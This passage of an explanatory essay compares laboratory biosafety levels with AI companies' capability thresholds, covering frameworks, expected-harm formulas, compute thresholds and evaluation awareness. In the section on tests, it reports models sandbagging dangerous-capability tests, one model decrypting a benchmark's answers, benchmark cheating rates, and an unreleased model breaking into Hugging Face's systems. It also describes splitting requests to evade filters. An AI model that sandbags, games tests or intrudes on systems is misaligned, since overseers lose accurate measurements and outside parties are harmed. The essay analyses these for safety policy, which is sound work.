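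Another response is to standardize the assessment itself. Cena-Diez (2026), in *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment*, compared ten guidance documents and found that they all rejected an automatic link between risk group and biosafety level, but left institutions to work out how to combine the factors. In Cena-Diez's protocol, assessors start with the risk group, rate the exposure the procedure creates, adjust for other factors and use a table to assign a level. The options include "BSL-2+", which falls between BSL-2 and BSL-3.

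Cena-Diez proposes to test whether different assessors reach the same answer by calculating Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two assessors agree on 80% of cases, and chance alone would make them agree on 50%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Cena-Diez is aiming for at least that, but the trial across several institutions has not happened yet. So far the protocol has matched WHO and US recommendations in six case studies, none of which involved a Group 4 microbe. Because Cena-Diez built it from those same recommendations, the match is weak evidence that it works. Even a high kappa would show only that assessors agreed, and they could all be wrong.

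The argument against automatic matching works well as advice to a competent laboratory but less well as a basis for regulating a careless one. NIH's 1996 system is a reasonable compromise because it sets a default level, allows departures from it and requires someone other than the investigator to approve them. However, the system depends on risk groups, and in 2026 NIH asked whether they were still useful.

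### Does higher containment prevent infections?

Kojima and colleagues wrote that there was "no evidence" that complex containment facilities made routine diagnostic work safer, or made research safer if it did not involve high concentrations and large volumes. This claim does not cover the most dangerous work, and the lack of evidence could mean either that the facilities do not improve safety or that nobody has measured whether they do.

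Blacksell and colleagues collected public reports of 309 laboratory infections, eight of them fatal, between 2000 and 2021. About 81% involved Risk Group 2 microbes, 13% Group 3 and 1% Group 4. The reviewers attributed 69% of the infections to procedural errors, 7% to needle sticks and 7% to spills.

The impression that ordinary work in ordinary laboratories is the greatest problem comes partly from a single outbreak of *Salmonella* Typhimurium in teaching and clinical laboratories. The outbreak accounts for 109 of the cases, possibly including some relatives of staff and students. Without it, the share from Group 2 falls to 71%. Like the older surveys, the review gives counts, not rates, so the three Group 4 infections could reflect excellent containment or simply how few people do such work.

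Better containment might have prevented some of the 69% of infections attributed to procedural errors, because the reviewers counted choosing the wrong protective equipment or containment device as a procedural error. Their list of causes also has no separate category for failed ventilation or other engineering faults, so the figures don't measure how often good engineering would have helped. The 69% therefore supports the argument that human factors cause most laboratory infections, which Kojima and colleagues based on an earlier review, less strongly than it appears to.

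A larger review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), counted 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. It identified needle sticks and ineffective use of protective equipment or containment as major risk factors, but described most causes as unknown or under-reported.

Evidence is missing even for some routine precautions. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *The Biosafety Research Road Map*, looked for studies to support laboratory practices with selected pathogens, including tuberculosis, anthrax and Lassa fever virus. They found little evidence on how often laboratories should recertify safety cabinets, although once a year is normal. Standards for airtightness differ between countries. Some laboratories require staff to shower before leaving even where there is no immediate risk of contamination, and it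 is unclear whether the shower is meant to remove microbes or just to make people change their clothes.

The reviewers called some of these habits biosafety "folklore" and suggested reviewing the value of risk groups as well. They said cumbersome precautions might make work more dangerous. During the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, laboratories prepared PCR samples inside flexible-film isolators, which the reviewers considered a workable alternative where resources were scarce.

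There is better evidence for some individual precautions than for the levels as a whole. Researchers at Camp Detrick, for example, dropped glass and plastic Petri dishes and measured how many bacteria each released. To compare BSL-3 with BSL-2, researchers would need infection rates for similar work at each level. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents, so even the number of infections is uncertain. The four levels are sensible engineering judgments, but their numbers do not correspond to measured reductions in risk.

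### One AI model, several sets of safeguards

A capability threshold classifies an AI model much as a risk group classifies a microbe. The classification alone is not enough to determine which safeguards each use of the model needs. Suppose a developer finds that a model could substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon, and then offers the model to four kinds of users.

If a retailer wants an assistant that answers questions about orders, the developer can block almost all biology questions with little effect on customers, who have no reason to ask them. A public chatbot is harder to protect because it has to help biology students while refusing attackers, so it needs more precise filters and a quick response to jailbreaks. A vaccine laboratory may need answers that those filters would block. The developer could loosen the filters for named researchers, as Anthropic does for some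 vetted partners, and compensate with identity checks and closer monitoring.

The fourth user wants an agent that can search the internet, run software and order laboratory supplies. The model has the same knowledge as before, but it can now act on it. Similarly, the same virus is riskier to work with when a centrifuge can put it into the air. The developer might require a person to approve each order. This resembles NIH's middle category for HIV, in which laboratories added stricter practices for a riskier procedure but stayed in the same building.

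Assessing each use separately also makes it easier for a developer to rationalize weaker safeguards. To limit this, the developer could apply the strictest safeguards by default once a model crosses the threshold. A product team that wanted to relax them would have to show why its use was safer, and someone outside the team would have to approve the change.

A developer has to match its security against theft to its model's most dangerous capability, even if it uses the model only to run a shopping assistant. A hospital can test a patient's blood for HIV without growing a large stock of the virus, but the developer still holds the model's complete weights, which a thief could use without the assistant's restrictions.

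## Capability thresholds: what companies and governments have defined

Capability thresholds trigger stronger safeguards based on what an AI model can do. The two alternatives are risk thresholds, which limit the expected harm or the probability of harm, and compute thresholds, which are set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

Suppose a government wants extra safeguards on models that could help criminals break into computers. It could write any of these rules:

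- **Compute:** the safeguards apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.
- **Capability:** they apply to any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help.
- **Risk:** they apply to any model whose release would add more than $1 billion a year to expected damage from cyber attacks.

A developer can check the compute rule from its own records, even before training starts. Checking the capability rule requires building a practice network and letting the model attack it. The risk rule also requires an estimate of how many criminals would use the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes compute as easy to measure but a very imperfect guide to danger, and risk estimates as a direct measure of danger that is still highly unreliable. It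 places capabilities between the two on both counts.

Governments have mostly let companies choose how to define their thresholds. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate mitigation. They could base these thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates or other factors. Most chose capabilities, and METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it compared, as Anterola, Ball and colleagues note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026).

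### The parts of a capability threshold

A complete threshold specifies whom the model helps, what they can then do, what baseline the help is measured against, and how much harm could follow. Companies agree most closely on biology. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, compares the wording of six members' thresholds as of May 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It finds that all six use some version of the same test, which is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or use biological weapons, compared with other available resources.

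The details vary more. Amazon's threshold concerns people without subject-matter expertise, and Meta's concerns small groups with low or moderate skill. Microsoft has separate provisions for people with doctorates. Amazon and Meta compare the model with other tools available today, whereas OpenAI compares it with tools available in 2021.

All six also describe the amount of help with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves what these words mean. For example, suppose 10% of amateurs complete a harmless test task using textbooks and 15% complete it with a model's help. One developer could call this a 50% improvement and apply the safeguards, while another could call it an increase of five percentage points and release the model without them.

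A person who understands a procedure may still be unable to carry it out. Amazon therefore asks whether a non-expert could succeed "reliably", and Meta asks whether small groups could do so "consistently". The Frontier Model Forum adds that information alone may not be enough for someone who lacks a laboratory or materials. It recommends using the shared threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards.

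### Biological and chemical misuse

The table divides the three leading developers' thresholds into these parts. Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4 of its policy (July 2026). OpenAI's comes from its April 2025 framework, which the company was still applying in September 2026. For Google DeepMind, the table uses the wording that the Frontier Model Forum recorded in May 2025.

| Threshold | Who gets help | To do what | Baseline | Harm |
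|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain chemical or biological weapons, and use them | None stated | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
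| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | More frequent attacks with known threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or have the model produce a regulated or new one without human help | None stated | Possibly millions of deaths |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | Use scientific methods that have both peaceful and harmful applications | None stated | A substantially greater ability to cause mass casualties |

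The thresholds for helping amateurs are similar enough that a model crossing one would probably cross the others, but the thresholds for helping experts differ more. A model that greatly helped a team of PhDs but did not help amateurs could cross Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons and OpenAI's Critical threshold. It might not cross Google DeepMind's threshold, which concerns actors with few resources.

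OpenAI's Critical threshold also has a condition that a model meets by completing the work itself, without a user, when connected to suitable equipment. The danger here comes from what the model can do alone, so uplift to a person is the wrong measure.

Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons used to be more precise. The May 2025 version compared people who had full access to the model with people who had the online resources of 2023, assuming both groups had funding and up to a year to work. The current version has no baseline or time limit. Anthropic can still use the old comparison in its tests, but outsiders can no longer use the policy to check whether a test was the right one.

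The companies' thresholds also cover different weapons. Google DeepMind's category includes radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI moved those to a list of subjects for further research, partly because fully studying nuclear weapons development requires access to classified information. Anthropic's current thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons.

Legal definitions of catastrophe are much broader than the companies' own. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A cyber attack that cost $2 billion would exceed California's damage threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's. Anthropic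 uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, gives existential threats as an example, and deals with statutory definitions in separate documents.

### Cyber attack

OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

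In the September 2025 edition that Anterola and colleagues quote, a model crosses Google DeepMind's threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

OpenAI's wording is thus closer to a measure of hazard, and Google DeepMind's to a measure of risk. Suppose a model can automate attacks on ordinary company networks, but companies use the same model to repair their software before criminals can exploit it. The model has reached OpenAI's High threshold but may not have reached Google DeepMind's, because the expected harm has hardly changed. Still, Anterola and colleagues judge that these two thresholds describe roughly the same harm and that the companies could agree on a common one. They see no prospect yet of a common standard at OpenAI's Critical level, because neither Google DeepMind nor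 Anthropic has an equivalent.

Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 of its policy described cyber attacks as a possible serious risk but left the exact threshold for later. Version 3.0 dropped the category, and it is still missing from the table of thresholds in version 3.4. The company still tests its models for cyber capabilities and can add safeguards, but no threshold in its policy requires it to.

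Cybersecurity is now the area where a threshold has had the most visible effect. Before OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level, experts tested the model against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

### Automated AI research

Developers worry about models that can do AI research because such models could speed up the development of every other dangerous capability. Developers base their thresholds for this capability on how much of the research a model can do or how much faster the field is moving, rather than on one kind of attack.

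Anthropic's threshold is met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second is that the speed of AI progress has doubled, plausibly in part because of the automation of research.

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, which produces a ninefold gain. Two such years produce a gain of 9 × 9, or 81, so progress has doubled if a single year brings an 81-fold gain, not an 18-fold one. Making every researcher twice as productive might not be enough, because other things, such as a shortage of computing power, may slow research.

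OpenAI's High threshold is much lower. A model reaches it if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it is a better AI research scientist than any human, or if it leads to a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024 and that pace continues for several months.

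If AI tripled the rate of progress, it could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold without meeting OpenAI's speed test. The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares progress with 2024, while Anthropic compares it with the rate it would expect and the fastest extended progress it saw before AI contributed much to the research.

Tests of speed detect an acceleration only after it has begun, which OpenAI acknowledges by calling its own test a "lagging indicator". A company that took four months to confirm a fivefold acceleration would by then have made as much progress as it used to make in 20 months. A test of what the model can do might give an earlier warning.

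Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold based on the speed of AI progress. It requires a measure of progress, a normal trend, and a check on whether a new model breaks that trend. They conclude that this threshold would cover all three companies' existing language, which makes agreement easier here than in cyber attack or biology.

### What a crossing triggers

The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and defines its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, as the minimum sets of abilities a model would need to do so. For each level, the current edition gives a mitigation approach and a recommended level of security, according to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

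Anthropic and OpenAI list the following responses. A misaligned model, in the table, is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend.

| Threshold | Planned response |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | "ASL-3" protections: filters on requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, a continual search for jailbreaks, and security against theft |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses of the model; advice to policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats |
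| Anthropic, automated research | Ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of the model's behavior, and outside review of risk reports |
| OpenAI, High in biology and chemistry | Security controls during development, and safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| OpenAI, High in cyber attack | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside the company |
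| OpenAI, High in AI research | Security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical in any area | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

A company can define a threshold long before it knows what to do when a model crosses it, as OpenAI did with its Critical threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI had no safeguard standard for Critical models and expected to write one before building such a model. In August 2026, with Astra close to the threshold, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

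OpenAI did pause some training for two weeks after an unreleased model other than Astra broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. It then resumed on a smaller scale under stricter controls. On August 28 it restarted a large training run, and on September 1 it announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, with limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

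The new safeguards addressed both malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model itself. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers, such as automatic filters and monitoring, would have to catch the remaining 8.5%. These safeguards may be good, but nobody could have told from the 2025 framework whether they were the ones "Critical" required.

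Anthropic's policy has a different gap, between what the company plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers protect their models' weights well enough to stop even well-resourced attackers, roughly the fourth security level defined by the research institute RAND. For itself, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because a careful developer that paused could leave less careful ones to set the pace of AI development.

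OpenAI may also lower its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first announce the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

Even the full set of safeguards has known weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum notes in a taxonomy that filters can miss a dangerous project if the user splits it into innocent-looking requests or spreads them over several accounts. Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but users with access to its weights may be able to restore that knowledge with modest additional training.

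### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

None of this explains why a threshold should be at one level of ability rather than another. Neither OpenAI nor its competitors have published how many additional attacks they would tolerate. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies should decide how much risk is acceptable and then work out which capabilities would create more risk than that.

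Other industries already set such limits. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in this approach. A public limit makes it easier to compare the risks a company takes with the risks society accepts elsewhere. It also helps a company decide how to divide its safety budget between areas such as biology and cyber attack. A company that commits to a limit in advance will find it harder to call a worrying estimate acceptable after seeing it. Because the limit applies to the result, developers can replace an early safeguard when they invent a better one.

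The main difficulty is that nobody can estimate the risks well. Aviation regulators have decades of flight records, while AI developers have almost no history of catastrophes to study. A company that had to keep a risk below 1% would also be tempted to choose assumptions that produced an estimate of 0.9%. Even a perfect estimate would leave hard questions about how to weigh harm against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how cautious to be when the evidence is uncertain.

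For these reasons Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to decide which safety measures a plant needs. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limits, which seems right, since the public would bear most of the harm.

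This goes further than biosafety, where none of the four official risk-group definitions compared earlier states how many infections would be acceptable. Microbiologists could manage without such a number partly because they had experience with most of the microbes on their lists. AI developers are setting thresholds for abilities that no model has yet had, so they have more reason to state their assumptions.

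### Expected harm: a worked example

Anterola and colleagues show how a company might connect capabilities to risk. For each kind of attack they calculate:

Expected harm per year = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. AI's contribution is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it:

Added harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

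The total is the sum over all kinds of attack.

In a hypothetical case, criminals break into small companies' computers and demand money. A new model lets them attack more companies and succeed slightly more often, but each successful attack does the same damage as before.

| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 1,000 | 5% | $200,000 | $10 million |
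| With the model | 1,500 | 6% | $200,000 | $18 million |

The model adds $8 million a year. The extra attempts alone would have added $5 million, and the better success rate alone would have added $2 million. The remaining $1 million comes from the extra attempts also succeeding more often.

Those figures apply to a model that any customer can use through a public API, which lets customers send requests to the model while it stays on the developer's computers. For other kinds of access, Anterola and colleagues multiply the result by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for public API access and lower for restricted access. It can be higher for open weights, which anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards and retrain the model.

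| Access | Invented factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted customers only | 0.1 | $0.8 million |
| Public API | 1 | $8 million |
| Open weights | 2 | $16 million |

The factor of 0.1 must apply only to the added harm. Multiplying the whole $18 million by it would give $1.8 million, which would wrongly imply that releasing the model to a few customers would prevent most of the attacks criminals were already making.

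If the company had set its limit at $5 million a year, it could release this model to vetted customers but would need stronger safeguards before offering it to the public. The model's capabilities are the same in each row, so a capability threshold alone would not distinguish between them.

A small gain in ability can also have a large effect when an attack has several steps and all of them must succeed. Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance that an attack succeeds by multiplying the chances of success at each step. An attack with four steps and a 50% chance at each succeeds about 6% of the time. If a model raises each chance to 60%, the attack succeeds about 13% of the time, so the expected harm roughly doubles.

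The formula is simple, but its inputs are hard to find. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. People reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, about one-thirtieth of that estimate. The paper's evidence of what AI can do comes from tests in which models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. These tests are repeatable, but they do not measure how often criminals would succeed against real companies.

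The paper describes its values for attack volumes, success rates and exposure factors as assumptions chosen for illustration. The evidence is weakest on how much restricted access reduces harm, and the decision in the example depends on that estimate. If the exposure factor for vetted customers were 0.7 instead of 0.1, the added harm would be $5.6 million, and the company could no longer release the model to them under its limit. The method is useful now for showing which assumption two people disagree about, but it is not yet good enough to decide releases.

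### Why biology has no number yet

Anterola and colleagues apply the same method to biological misuse and conclude that the evidence is too limited to support any numerical threshold. They instead use the formula to identify what evidence is missing.

A likely reason is that biological attacks are rare. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, and researchers can use such records to check some estimates of cyber harm. No comparable record exists for biological attacks. If experts could narrow the rate of attempts only to between one a century and one a year, and the chance of success only to between 0.1% and 10%, their highest estimate of expected harm would be 10,000 times their lowest, even if they agreed on the harm from each successful attack.

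Companies' wording is most alike in biology, where they also have the least evidence for putting the threshold at any particular point. Their agreement may reflect good judgment, but it may also come from consulting the same experts and reading each other's policies. Developers can test whether a model helps amateurs with harmless laboratory tasks, but they can't yet calculate how much that help would add to the expected number of deaths.

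### Compute thresholds as a first filter

Governments have relied more than companies on training compute to set thresholds. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing "systemic risk", and its provider has to meet stricter requirements. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the US government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

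Koessler and colleagues recommend using training compute thresholds only as an initial screen to find models that deserve closer attention. Training compute is a proxy for ability, and ability is a proxy for risk. The number of operations used in training does not show whether a model learned biology, how well its filters work or who can use it.

Training compute also becomes a less accurate proxy for capability as training methods improve. If developers needed half as many operations each year to reach the same capability, then three years after training a model with 10^26 operations, they could train an equally capable one with 1.25 × 10^25, far below the American threshold.

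A regulator could keep lowering the numerical threshold, but that would also cover weaker models that were trained less efficiently. It could instead cover any model below the threshold that does well on tests of dangerous capabilities.

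## How far the comparison between microbes and AI models holds

The case for modeling AI safeguards on biosafety levels depends on four premises:

1. Specialists can rank hazards before anyone puts them to use.
2. The thing they rank stays the same while they measure it.
3. Working safeguards exist for each level.
4. Those safeguards address the way harm actually happens.

If all of this were as true of AI models as it is of microbes, developers could sort models into levels and assign a set of safeguards to each level, much as laboratories do.

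### Ranking hazards without a record of harm

Microbiologists could consult thousands of recorded infections when they ranked microbes. AI developers have almost no catastrophes to study, and their records of smaller harms are recent. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the news outlet WDBO, unnamed actors tried to use the models for research that could have led to biological weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* calls the report the industry's first known admission of such misuse. These cases show that people try to misuse models in this way, but not how often an attempt would succeed or how many people it would harm.

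Developers therefore rely on indirect evidence, which has changed quickly. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) discusses two small studies from late 2023 and early 2024. In one, people who planned a mock attack with a chatbot's help did not do significantly better than people who had a search engine. In the other, experts with access to GPT-4 scored higher on all five measures of planning, but the differences could have been due to chance.

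By 2026, however, frontier systems had beaten expert baselines on some computer-based biology tasks, though physical skill and unwritten know-how remained substantial barriers in the laboratory (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of Anthropic's testing, notes that the company already treats several Claude models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons, a judgment it reached without waiting for an attack.

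When there is no record of harm, one way to rank hazards is to ask what currently stops people from causing it. Pannu and colleagues took a 2018 US National Academies list of barriers to dangerous biological work and noted which emerging AI abilities might lower each one. A model that can troubleshoot a laboratory procedure lowers a different barrier from one that can predict how a genetic change will affect a virus. Evaluators can use this approach to decide what to test, but not to estimate the size of the resulting risk.

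The tests also need a high enough scale. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, says the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models now score too near the top for the tests to tell them apart. In biology, Anterola and colleagues found that version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy no longer specified in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed a threshold. That leaves more room for judgment, including motivated judgment.

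Biosafety officials had less evidence than the case counts suggest. Investigators often could not find the cause of an infection, and a newly discovered microbe has no record of past infections. But most laboratory accidents were small, so a microbe that officials had ranked too low could infect a few people and prompt a correction. An AI capability threshold meant to prevent thousands of deaths can't safely be corrected that way. Cyber attacks are the partial exception, because smaller crimes are common enough to provide some warning.

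### Tests that a model can recognize

A dropped dish of bacteria releases the same droplets whether or not anyone is sampling the air, but an AI model may respond differently if its instructions look like a test. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness", a term that does not imply consciousness.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this ability in 12 models. Their collection contained 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether its likely purpose was to get a practical task done or to measure the model's performance. An answer of "test" counted as 1 and "real use" as 0, and the transcript's score was the average:

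P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

Here K is the number of questions and each v is one answer. Four "test" answers out of five give a score of 0.8. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen example of real use, counting ties as half. Guessing would produce 0.5, and perfect discrimination would produce 1. The models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best.

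Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat these results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has verified. Models also mistake real use for a test. In a separate experiment, six models judged real coding conversations, and the average score was around 0.5. A model that behaves differently whenever it suspects a test would therefore sometimes do so with real customers too, which would make the test less misleading than one would expect from the recognition scores.

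Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models act much the same whether or not they remark that they are in a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

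This may explain a result that at first seems to contradict it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick, tentative experiment that added a line to one task saying it belonged to a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line revealed both that the task was part of a benchmark and what the benchmark measured, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

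Awareness of being tested appears to be a growing problem in Anthropic's own tests. Its reviewers use tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether this awareness shaped a concrete choice. They found that it had in 43% of transcripts from an automated behavior audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

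Evaluation awareness has already undermined an outside assessment of one model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. It found no egregious misbehavior, but the model's output referred so often to being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments, according to Anthropic documentation quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. METR (2026) raised the same concern as its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by that model.

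Those tests measured how a model behaves, whereas a capability threshold depends on what it can do. The equivalent worry for capability tests is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that a model might do this because a high score on a test of biological or cyber ability could lead to retraining or withdrawal.

Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task 60% of the time, and the developer's threshold is 50%. The model recognizes half its tests and deliberately fails a fifth of those. Its measured success rate is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2), or 54%, so it still crosses the threshold. If it fails two-fifths of the tests it recognizes, the measured rate drops to 48% and the developer misses the crossing. The recognition rate is the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell from it alone how wrong the measurement is.

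A model's awareness that it is being tested can also raise its score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, when tested on finding obscure information online, sometimes worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A high score on that test could therefore reflect skill at breaking the test instead of skill at searching. This matters less for a dangerous task if evaluators can inspect the finished work, since one genuine success proves the ability. A failure, however, remains ambiguous even after careful inspection.

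One remedy, proposed in the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, is to take real conversations, remove identifying details, and see how a new model would have responded. This should help find everyday misbehavior, but ordinary conversations include few serious attempts to build a weapon. Developers still need tests for capability thresholds that look like the dangerous task, and those may be the easiest for a model to recognize.

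### Safeguards still under development

A technician can measure the airflow in a safety cabinet and check its filter for leaks, but most AI safeguards can't be measured this directly. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it tested them largely by having people, including outsiders paid to report flaws, attack them. It warned that the protections' effectiveness "may shift dynamically".

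Unlike airborne droplets, attackers get better at defeating safeguards. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built an automated system for attacking its own biological-weapons filters. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human attempts in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It needed one or two days, while the human contests had run for weeks or months. The system gives the company a better test than it had before, but it also means that a filter that withstood human attackers in April might fail against automated ones in October.

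A good safeguard can also be switched off without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Laboratories have equivalent failures, such as a cabinet with a broken fan. Their usual yearly check might not have caught this eleven-month gap any sooner. Software can be checked continuously, which would be a better standard for AI models than a yearly check.

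Developers who lack a precise safeguard can use a blunt one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because dangerous and ordinary research can look alike. This is like sending every blood sample to a high-containment laboratory. It is probably safer, but it shuts out many people with good reasons to use the service.

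Safeguards for models that act on their own are newer still. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are "poorly understood". Biosafety specialists also lack good evidence that each containment level reduces infections by a known amount. But they can usually test the individual parts of a containment system, and tested parts keep working if someone maintains them.

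### Accidents and attacks

Biosafety levels exist mainly to prevent accidents. A shower at the exit may wash a virus off a careless scientist, but it will not stop a malicious one from carrying out a vial. Many AI thresholds instead concern people who want to cause harm and are looking for help.

Biology has separate lists for this purpose. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a list of potential terrorist agents in 1999, in three categories with A as the highest threat. The European Commission drew up its list after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the anthrax letters that followed. Russia has one too. Tian and Zheng compared these threat lists with laboratory risk groups:

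| Agent | NIH risk group | EU risk group | US threat category | EU threat level | Russian threat group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 2 | 3 | A | Very high | 1 |
| Botulism bacterium (its toxin on the threat lists) | 2 | 2 | A | Very high | 1 |
| Plague bacterium | 3, some strains 2 | 3 | A | Very high | 1 |
| Marburg virus | 4 | 4 | A | Very high | 1 |
| Tuberculosis bacterium | 3 | 3 | Not listed | High | Not listed |
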